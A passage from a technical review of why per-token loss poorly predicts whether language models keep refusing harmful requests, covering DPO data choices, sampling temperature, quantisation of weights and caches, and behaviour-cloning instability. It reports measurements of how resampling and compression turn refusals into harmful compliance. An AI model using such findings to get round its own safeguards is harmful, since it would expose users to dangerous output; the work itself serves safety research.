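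This warning can be false. With filtered pairs, the preferred responses also became less likely, by 27.7 nats for Llama, yet the model refused more often, presumably in different words. Next-token loss made the preferred responses more likely but increased refusals less than filtering did, so ranking the two remedies by likelihood puts them in the wrong order.

Likelihood has helped in choosing checkpoints for other tasks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for models that carry out tasks using software tools. It found that whether the preferred responses had become more likely than in the original model was a better guide than the size of the gap between preferred and rejected responses, or how often the model ranked them correctly.

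### Later tests and remedies

Later studies also found displacement outside the training data. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell on a held-out test set.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on general instructions in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, and it did less well. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to those of a reference model, adjusting for length. Plain DPO scored 9.4%. Keeping the 90% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores gave 8.1%, keeping 50% gave 6.2%, and adding next-token loss gave 4.3%. They did not measure refusals, so these results don't contradict the safety experiment, but the lower scores suggest that either remedy could make a model less useful.

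Pang and colleagues got a better score, 14.4%, by applying DPO to pairs whose quality ratings were far apart and ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the preferred responses from the remaining, more similar pairs. They also didn't need to compute CHES scores, which took 50 minutes on hardware that could complete the training in 40.

Other researchers have changed the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquaredPO, a version of DPO designed to resist displacement, and tests it on summaries and general chat. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against rejected responses that are already very unlikely, because pushing them down further teaches the model little and can suppress other responses.

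Making the two responses in a pair as different as possible can also backfire. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts. In one version, the preferred responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model being trained. In another, the model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives the harmful-response rates on 100 test requests and includes results for the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

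| Model | GPT-4o against own response | Human-labelled pairs | Best against worst of own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 41% | 29% |

When the models trained on GPT-4o's responses, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few updates. The loss stayed much higher and fell slowly when they trained on their own responses, but the resulting models were safer. The lower loss accompanied worse behaviour for a different reason than in the earlier experiment. The researchers suggest that the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of learning what made a response safe. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the models' own almost perfectly.

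They could not identify which features of style were responsible. A related test paired human-chosen responses with a model's own. Matching the responses' average length lowered the harmful-response rate only from 51% to 49%, and removing formatting differences raised it to 60%. Across all the datasets, the safest models were trained on pairs that were moderately easy for the classifier to separate.

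This fits Razin and colleagues' result if what matters is whether a response refuses. Two refusals differ too little in that respect, while responses from GPT-4o and a weaker model differ in many others. Pairing a refusal with a harmful answer from the same model avoids both problems, but a model that already refuses nearly every request will rarely give the harmful answers these pairs need.

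## Changing refusals without training: temperature and compressed weights

A model can start refusing less often without any further training. Raising the sampling temperature changes how often it refuses but doesn't change its weights, so the standard loss on safety demonstrations stays the same. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, changes the loss, sometimes only slightly. In several experiments, it changed how often the model refused far more than it changed the loss, though not always in the same direction.

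### How temperature works

A sampler with temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{u_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{u_w/T}}$$

Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities and temperatures below 1 sharpen them. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

With two candidate openers, one that refuses and one that complies, sampling at temperature $T$ also divides the refusal margin by $T$. A refusal opener with a probability of 98% has a margin of 3.89. At temperature 2, the margin falls to 1.95 and the probability to 87.5%.

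| Refusal opener at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.96% | 87.5% | refuses |
| 55% | 59.9% | 52.5% | refuses |
| 2% | 0.04% | 12.5% | complies |

A higher temperature moves every request towards an even split between refusing and answering, so the model also refuses more of the requests it would usually answer. Temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order.

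Real vocabularies have many more candidates, and flattening raises the probabilities of the unlikely ones by the largest factor. If 100 other tokens had shared the remaining 2% equally, the refusal opener's probability would have fallen to 41% at temperature 2. Samplers often discard very unlikely tokens first, which keeps the text coherent at high temperatures.

The standard loss uses the probabilities at temperature 1, so it is the same for every column in the table. A developer could compute the loss at the temperature the model will run at, but would learn little about refusals from it. If each token in the 100-token worked example has only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the mean loss from 0.198 to 0.383 nats, and the opener accounts for only 0.001 nats of that increase.

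### Refusals at temperature 2

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* measured the effect of temperature on refusals in seven chat models, using 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmless. Each model first responded to the prompts under greedy decoding, then responded again at temperature 2 to the ones it had refused. On average, 91.9% of the new samples were still refusals. The figure ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8 27B on one test set to 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on another.

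Sampling repeatedly makes it more likely that a model will answer a prompt it first refused. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of failing each time, the expected share would be 57%. Part of the difference arises because the 8.1% figure counts incoherent responses as failures, while the ten-sample figures exclude them. Failures probably also cluster on prompts that the model only narrowly refused.

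In Qwen2.5 7B, 43% of samples departed from the greedy refusal within the first four tokens. About half of those switched to a different way of refusing, and the rest no longer matched any known refusal opening.

The proposed fix has the model begin its response with greedy decoding. After each token, a program checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal. If it could not, the program discards the text and samples a response from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text still matches a known refusal when it ends, the user gets that refusal. This method raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts the model did not refuse. The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

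Most of the refusals the program missed opened with a deflection, an objection or unfamiliar refusal wording. The fix also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts and adds no protection where the model would have complied under greedy decoding.

Temperature does not affect every model this way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that the higher one always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), a model refused at a temperature of 0.9 but gave a harmful answer at 0.7, although two single responses can easily differ by chance.

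### Different runs, different answers

A random seed fixes the sequence of random choices a sampler makes, so changing the seed can change the response even when the model, request and temperature stay the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four chat models on 876 harmful requests, running each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

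At a fixed temperature of 1, the label varied with the seed for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. Much of this variation was between refusal and partial compliance. Across all temperatures, counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average share of requests with mixed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%. Labels were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text, perhaps because the models' training included no clear rule for them.

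The share of fully compliant responses was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, so more variation did not mean more compliance. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help.

Even at temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests had mixed labels. Greedy decoding should produce identical text, but hardware rounding can vary between runs and change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. For Qwen2.5 7B, all five responses were identical for only 17.6% of requests. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five responses were identical.

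One response per request is therefore a noisy test. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response had the same label as the majority of the five seeds 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.034. A 4-bit format has 16 possible values per weight, and small groups of weights usually share a scale. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable, and that people often check only its capability.

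The rounding errors pass through the network and shift the logits. As in the near-tie from the worked example, greedy decoding switches from refusing to complying when the shift towards compliance exceeds the refusal margin.

### A formula for flips

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned this reasoning into a prediction for reward models, where the margin $m$ is the difference between the original model's scores for two responses to the same request. If quantisation adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that the preference flips is

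$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The chance of a flip is 50% at an exact tie, 16% when the margin equals $\sigma$, 2.3% at $2\sigma$ and 0.1% at $3\sigma$.

Under the formula, margins of the same size are equally likely to flip in either direction, but the noise can still lower the refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. Sixty of the refusals have a margin of +1, the other 30 have margins too large to flip, and the ten requests it answers have a margin of −1. With $\sigma = 1$, quantisation turns about 9.5 refusals into compliance and 1.6 compliant answers into refusals. The refusal rate falls to 82% because more requests had margins just above zero than just below it.

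In tests of eight reward models with up to four kinds of 4-bit quantisation each, quantisation flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of preferences on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. In each case, at least 89% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. Small models had more flips because more of their decisions had margins that small. With one common 4-bit format, 24.9% of decisions were below $2\sigma$ for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 7.0% for one with 8 billion.

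The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and format. On new pairs from the same benchmark, its predicted flip rate was off by 2.35 percentage points on average, while the flip rate measured on a small sample was off by 0.99.

But it predicted too few flips for some generative judges, which are language models that pick a response by writing "A" or "B". For Qwen2.5 3B in one format, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Decisions with margins of three to five times $\sigma$ flipped, which normally distributed noise should almost never cause. This failure matters for refusals because choosing between "I" and "Sure" is more like choosing between "A" and "B" than like comparing two scores.

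*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found a better fit to the formula in two diffusion language models, which fill in several positions in a text at once. Quantisation flipped 47% of token choices with margins below 0.1 in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the formula predicts.

Another possibility is that quantisation shrinks margins in a regular way. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues proposed that the new margin is roughly $cm + b$, with $c$ usually below 1. Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision because it doesn't change the margin's sign. Flips must therefore come from the offset $b$ or from remaining noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* applied such a fit to small decision models and predicted flip rates to within 1.3 points. When Shewale and colleagues added shrinkage and an offset to their own formula, its predictions improved in only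 17 of the 30 combinations.

### Why averages can stay still

An average can stay almost the same while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed this for question answering. Six kinds of quantisation changed a model's accuracy on seven benchmarks by no more than two points, but up to 13.6% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

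Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers had smaller margins, which helps explain why so many became right even though a random change should usually do harm. On one benchmark, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit format changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. There were fewer wrong answers to begin with, so the changes in each direction roughly balanced.

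Perplexity can hide changes in a similar way. On a sample of Wikipedia text, the log-probabilities from the quantised models looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. Noise with a mean of zero leaves the average log-probability, and therefore perplexity, unchanged, however large the noise is. Changes in refusals need not cancel out, because a harmful answer to one request does not make up for an extra refusal elsewhere.

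There is also a mathematical reason for decisions to change faster than loss. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, considers a small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ to the logits. The margin between the top two tokens moves in proportion to $\epsilon$, but the KL divergence between the original and disturbed models grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2$:

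$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p}(\Delta u)$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the change in each token's logit, and the variance weights tokens by their original probabilities. Halving a small disturbance therefore roughly halves the number of flips but reduces the KL divergence to about a quarter. On text sampled from the original model, the expected rise in per-token loss is exactly this KL divergence, so the loss is least sensitive when the disturbance is small.

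Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and found that, for a given model and type of text, the share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, was easier to interpret because the share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times its value. These measurements used teacher forcing and counted every position equally, so they show how often the top token changed, not how often refusals were lost.

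### Good text, fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer could skip safety tests on a compressed model if its text was still good. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, with six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality cut-off.

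| Model | Format | Change in text similarity (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
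| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The other two are formats for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and use about 3 and 2 bits per weight. The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. In Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit llama.cpp format, the refusal rate, as labelled by a judge model, changed by less than 3 points for every model.

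Kadadekar measured "quality" by the text's coherence and its similarity to reference answers, not by per-token loss, so the results are a warning about summary scores in general rather than direct evidence about loss. The size of the drops also depends on how refusals are counted. The largest change was 57 points with the judge's labels, instead of 68. When a second judge model relabelled 11,470 responses, all ten cases stayed in the same category.

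Kadadekar found no reliable difference between dangerous and harmless versions in the change in first-token entropy, which takes little compute to measure. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. One possible reason for the result is that entropy does not depend on which token is more likely. In the two-opener example, it is 0.098 nats whether the refusal opener has a probability of 98% or 2%.

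The wording of the openings was more informative, because versions that had lost more refusals tended to begin their remaining ones in more varied ways. A score based on the variety and length of refusals flagged all ten cases and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. Kadadekar tuned the score on the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on others.

### Perplexity and refusals side by side

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, came closer to testing loss by reporting perplexity alongside refusals. They left the weights at full precision and quantised the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

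With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, or 0.03 nats per token, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. This figure doesn't count any requests the model began refusing, so the overall refusal rate may have fallen by less.

With a 6-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold and its refusals collapsed. High perplexity did not reliably indicate lost refusals, though. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity reached 31 with a 3-bit cache, but only 1.7% of its refusals turned into compliance. Gemma 2 9B kept refusing with caches as small as 3 bits, then lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits, when its perplexity also jumped.

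Xu and colleagues argue that refusals depend on a few directions in the model's internal representations, whereas perplexity reflects all of them. When a quantiser uses one scale for many channels, that scale has to cover the channel with the widest range of values, so the other channels are rounded coarsely. If the information about refusing is in those other channels, rounding can erase it with little effect on ordinary text.

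The remedies fit this account in some models. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Gemma's losses at 2 bits to 2.7% and Mistral's at 4 bits to 7.3%, but it barely helped Qwen. Keeping the cache for the first two layers at full precision cut Qwen's losses at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%. Qwen's responses always departed from the original at the first token, while Mistral's did so anywhere from the first token to the 31st, so checking only the first token could miss some changes.

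Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, compared perplexity on Wikipedia text with accuracy on a safety question benchmark. The crudest 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B did very badly on both. Among the better ones, versions with lower perplexity did not always have higher safety accuracy. The version with the lowest perplexity, 8.29, scored 57.5% on safety, while one with a perplexity of 8.41 scored 60.1%. Before quantisation, the base model had a lower perplexity than the chat model, 6.14 against 7.23, but its safety score was 12 points lower. Answering questions about safety is a different task from refusing harmful requests, so these scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model would refuse.

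### Rounding error against random noise

None of these comparisons shows whether quantisation affects refusals in ways that other disturbances of the same size would not. Kaya tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding.

In one setting, the model generated its whole response to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% after 4-bit quantisation. In the other setting, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request. Qwen2.5 3B went on to give harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. A human rater's labels gave a larger estimated increase of 19.4 points, but with a wide margin of error. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B each changed significantly in only one of the two settings, and Qwen3 4B in neither.

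The 4-bit version of Llama refused more requests, but it was no better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak was also 5.7 percentage points higher.

Kaya then built versions of Llama and Qwen2.5 with artificial errors the same size as the rounding errors. Some versions shuffled the real errors within each group of weights, and some replaced them with random noise. A mirror version reversed the sign of every error. The table gives the change in compliance relative to full precision, in percentage points.

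| Disturbance | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks | Qwen2.5 3B, compliant start |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Mirror version | +3.7 | −3.0 |

The shifts from the random versions averaged close to zero, though individual versions moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The mirror versions moved in the opposite direction to the real ones, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. Kaya concludes that the direction of the shift came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, not from a general tendency of the model when disturbed. The estimate of the effect of random errors is rough because there were only six random versions per model.

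This could explain why studies of quantisation disagree. Kadadekar found that the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused over 20 points less often. Kaya found that compliance did not change significantly in an AWQ version of the same model and fell 5.2 points in a GPTQ version. The two studies used different software to compress the model, so the rounding errors would have differed, but they also used different prompts.

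Loss poorly predicted which versions would change. Kaya measured it on the original models' replies to 200 harmless requests. Standard 4-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.038 nats for Llama and 0.144 for Qwen2.5, yet Llama had the larger shift on jailbreaks. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, raised Qwen2.5's loss by 0.265 nats without significantly changing how often it continued the compliant start. With 8-bit versions, the loss and the overall rates barely changed, but the judge's label still changed for 3% to 10% of the requests with a compliant start. Those changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so a few changed responses don't show that a compressed model refuses less.

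Kaya also scaled the rounding errors up and down. With the errors at half their real size, Llama complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often, more than half of the full effect, while its loss rose by only 0.005 nats, about an eighth of the full rise. This pattern would be expected if decisions change in proportion to a disturbance and loss changes with its square or faster. The loss on written refusals could have behaved differently, and might even have fallen, since Llama was refusing more.

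## A simulated walker whose loss was smooth and whose performance was not

Each training update changes a model's weights slightly, as rounding does. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied how much such small changes matter. They trained neural networks to control a simulated two-legged walker and measured loss and performance at the same checkpoints. The loss fell smoothly, but the walker's performance swung widely, even between consecutive updates.

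The experiment shows that behaviour can change greatly while the loss stays low and stable. The walker is only a partial model of refusals, though, because it can fail through many small errors, while a refusal may depend on a single word.

### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions. Each training example pairs a situation the expert faced with the action it took, and the loss measures how far the network's action is from the expert's. After training, the network acts alone, so its own actions affect the situations it faces next. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals works the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. In both cases, the loss measures the model's performance only in situations from the demonstrations, as in teacher forcing.

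Block and colleagues made the copying as easy as they could. In their main task, Walker2d, a network moves the joints of a simulated body and earns reward for walking forward without falling. The expert was a neural network that had learned by trial and error and always took the same action in the same situation. They recorded 1,000 of its runs, each 1,000 steps long, and used 900 for training and 100 for measuring the loss. The networks they trained were at least as large as the expert, so each could in principle have copied it exactly.

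At each checkpoint, the network controlled the walker from the same 20 starting positions, and the researchers averaged the rewards. They report rewards as a fraction of the expert's average.

### Good and bad networks side by side

In one run, Block and colleagues tested the network after every update between the 40,000th and the 50,000th. The reward varied by more than 50% of its maximum, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range.

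They then examined two checkpoints from this run. The network walked well after 115,000 updates and worse after 120,000. For each checkpoint, they computed the gradient of the loss on each of two random batches of 32 training examples, which gave two directions in which training might have moved the weights. They moved the weights by up to 100 small steps either way along both directions and tested all 40,401 combinations.

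Across this grid, the loss changed almost linearly, but the reward was erratic. Networks that walked well lay next to networks that walked badly, and a developer could not have used the loss to choose between them.

### What the 278 variations ruled out

The researchers tried 278 variations of the training set-up to find the cause. The table shows results for six of the networks, three of them transformers, the design used in most language models. All figures except the final loss cover the middle half of training. The last two columns show the effect of averaging recent weights, the most effective remedy.

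| Network | Final loss | Average reward | Range of reward | Average reward, averaged weights | Range of reward, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2 layers | 0.021 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple, 4 layers | 0.016 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple, 6 layers | 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.016 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 0.013 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
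| Transformer, 6 layers | 0.013 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Among these six, the networks with lower final losses earned less reward midway through training. Large differences in loss still mattered, as a much smaller network ended with a loss of 0.075 and averaged a reward of only 0.49.

The swings were not caused by a shortage of data, since the four-layer transformer's range was still 0.50 when it received fresh demonstrations at every update. Standard methods for preventing overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, didn't help and often made the swings worse. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, also made them worse in the transformer. Reducing it to a tenth of its usual strength cut the range from 0.56 to 0.17, and tripling it raised the range to 0.73.

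Larger batches and a faster decline in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, did reduce the swings. Both make the updates less noisy, so Block and colleagues concluded that noise in the gradients caused the swings. All six networks in the table matched the expert by the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen to zero. The swings were therefore mainly a risk for anyone who stopped earlier or kept the learning rate high.

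The swings also depended on the task. In Humanoid, another simulated walking task, the reward varied by only 0.03, and in a simple mathematical system that did not magnify errors there were almost no swings.

### How small errors grow

An invented example shows how two networks with the same loss can perform very differently. Suppose a walker is slightly off balance and the expert's actions keep the imbalance the same size. One network trained to copy the expert corrects slightly too much, so the imbalance shrinks by 0.5% at each step, while another corrects slightly too little, so it grows by 0.5%. Their actions differ from the expert's by the same amount, so they have the same loss on the expert's recordings. After 1,000 steps, the first network would reduce the imbalance to 0.7% of its original size. The second would increase it 147-fold if the walker didn't fall over first.

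Block and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a copy's action can differ from the expert's by up to $\delta$ times the size of the imbalance. There are systems in which, over $H$ steps, the worst such copy satisfies

$$\text{lost reward} \ge c_1 H\left(e^{c_2 H\delta}-1\right), \qquad \text{total loss} \le c_3 H\delta^2$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. The lost reward can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the loss stays small. Other copies with errors of similar size lose no reward at all.

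Training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the weights keep changing slightly even when the loss has nearly settled. These small changes can determine whether the network corrects its errors or magnifies them. Block and colleagues call this gradient variance amplification.

*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives a related result for robot arms. It adds an allowance for new situations to the validation loss, then multiplies the sum by how strongly the arm's controller amplifies errors. An upper limit on the chance of failure depends on this product. If the allowance is ignored, a loss of 0.02 with an amplification of 2 gives a better guarantee than a loss of 0.01 with an amplification of 10. This fits experiments by Bronars and colleagues, in which softer, more heavily damped controllers succeeded more often despite a higher validation loss.

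### Averaging the weights

The remedy in the table keeps a running average of the weights, known as an exponential moving average. After each update, the new average is

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\,\bar\theta_t + \gamma_t\,\theta_{t+1}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $\bar\theta$ for their average and $\gamma_t$ for the share given to the newest weights. Training continues from the current weights as usual, and only the tests use the average. Random movements in opposite directions partly cancel out. Averaging narrowed the four-layer transformer's range from 0.56 to 0.10 and left its final loss at 0.013.

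To explain why averaging works, Block and colleagues use a model with a single action and one adjustable weight. The loss rises smoothly as the weight moves away from its best value, but the reward drops abruptly once the distance exceeds $\epsilon$. With a constant learning rate, noise keeps pushing the weight past that threshold. The weight's average over training steps moves less and can stay within $\epsilon$ of the best value.

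Errors cannot accumulate in this model because it has only one action, which makes it a closer match to a refusal than the walker is. Greedy decoding produces a similar abrupt change in behavior when "Sure" becomes more probable than "I".

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, also found that less noisy updates helped. With 10,000 simulated demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 49% of trials after training at a constant learning rate. It succeeded in 60% after the same number of updates when the rate fell to zero over the last tenth of training. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the gap. With only 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the robot still failed every trial. Its success rate later reached 10%, although the loss had more than doubled by then.

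### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Block and colleagues also trained language models with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by other language models. They saved 100 consecutive checkpoints at each of three points in training. They then cut off 1,000 stories at four different places and had each checkpoint continue them using greedy decoding.

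The loss hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next, but the stories often changed. Consecutive checkpoints produced different continuations for 89.2% of the openings after about 5,000 updates, 76.5% after 10,000 and 53.0% after 15,000. With averaged weights, the figures were 4.9%, 2.3% and 1.1%. In one story from update 15,035, a boy and his dog fought over a ball, while in the version from update 15,036 they agreed to share it.

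This is much weaker evidence than the walker experiment, because the researchers did not judge whether the stories got better or worse, and they counted a single changed word the same as a new plot. They also trained models on Wikipedia, but reported only perplexity for those models, which averaging slightly improved.

Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, measured how averaging a model's weights during training affects the accuracy of its answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on general instructions and sampled 50 responses to each test question. Averaging improved accuracy, but the average lagged behind the current weights, which slowed learning. They corrected for this by adding a multiple of the distance the weights had moved since the start of training, and accuracy improved further. The averaging schedule that gave the best accuracy also raised the loss significantly, so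 choosing a schedule by loss would have favoured a less accurate model.

These tests did not cover refusals, but *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that averaging made fine-tuned Llama models safer, with similar performance on the new task. The paper attributes this to the average retaining part of the original model, including its safety training. If so, the lag that Block and Zhang tried to remove may help protect refusals.

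Noise is also unlikely to explain why Llama 2 Chat stopped refusing after six updates. The harmful examples all pushed the model towards compliance, and the harmful-response rate rose at every measurement rather than fluctuating. Averaging might slow such a change, but it can't cancel a consistent push in one direction.

### Many small errors or one choice

A slightly wrong movement always leaves the walker in a slightly wrong position. A small error in a language model's probabilities can leave the text unchanged, because the model outputs whole tokens. If greedy decoding still picks the same token, the next prediction starts from exactly the same text.

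*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions can take any value, the errors of a smooth imitator that always responds to a situation in the same way can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system that would dampen disturbances by itself. For separate choices such as tokens, under earlier theory, errors grow no faster than a power of the number of steps.

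*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee for an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation. If training minimises the log loss summed over every step of $n$ demonstrations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ measures how far the copy's complete sequences are from the expert's, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and $\delta$ is now the chance that the guarantee fails. Sequence length doesn't appear in the formula, so long responses are not necessarily harder to copy. But the guarantee concerns total loss, which can be high even when the average loss per token is low. Written refusals also vary in wording, so they do not come from an expert of this kind.

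A robot that must start moving before it can do its task is a closer parallel to a refusal. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of control network to make a robot arm pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then ran 930 trials. The most common failure was that the arm never moved, which happened in 47% of trials with one network, SmolVLA.

SmolVLA's error on held-out demonstrations was only weakly related to how often the arm started moving (rank correlation −0.18), but lower error strongly predicted success in trials where the arm did start (correlation −0.81). With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and another network, π0.5, had similar errors (4.98 and 5.11) and similar success rates once the arm had started (71% and 73%). SmolVLA succeeded in only 38% of all trials, compared with 73% for π0.5, almost entirely because SmolVLA's arm often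 stayed still.

The demonstrator started moving in every recording, but some recordings included pauses before the first movement, which rewarded a network for keeping still. Removing the pauses from the training data raised another network's successes from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. Dim lighting during the trials caused part of the problem, and it has no obvious equivalent in refusals.

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) proposes a score that gives early mistakes more weight. It rates each predicted action in a demonstration from 0 to 1, computes the running product of the ratings at each step, and averages those products. Suppose 99 of 100 actions score 1 and one scores 0.1. An ordinary average is 0.991 wherever the mistake falls. The average of the running products is 0.1 if the mistake comes first and 0.55 if it comes at step 51.

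In eight simulated tasks, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with success, compared with 0.52 for validation loss, though the estimate for validation loss was very uncertain. The advantage was clearer when the held-out examples were successful runs by trained networks, with correlations of 0.79 for the score and −0.10 for validation loss. Applied to refusals, a score like this would heavily penalise an unlikely first word but give little weight to a decision near the end.

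## Reasoning models, where the decision can come late

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. A safety demonstration can include both a trace and a refusal, and can be thousands of tokens long. The first few words of the answer largely determined whether Llama 2 Chat refused. With a reasoning model, the trace can determine this before the answer begins, though some models comply even after a trace that was heading towards refusal.

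### How far the trace determines the answer

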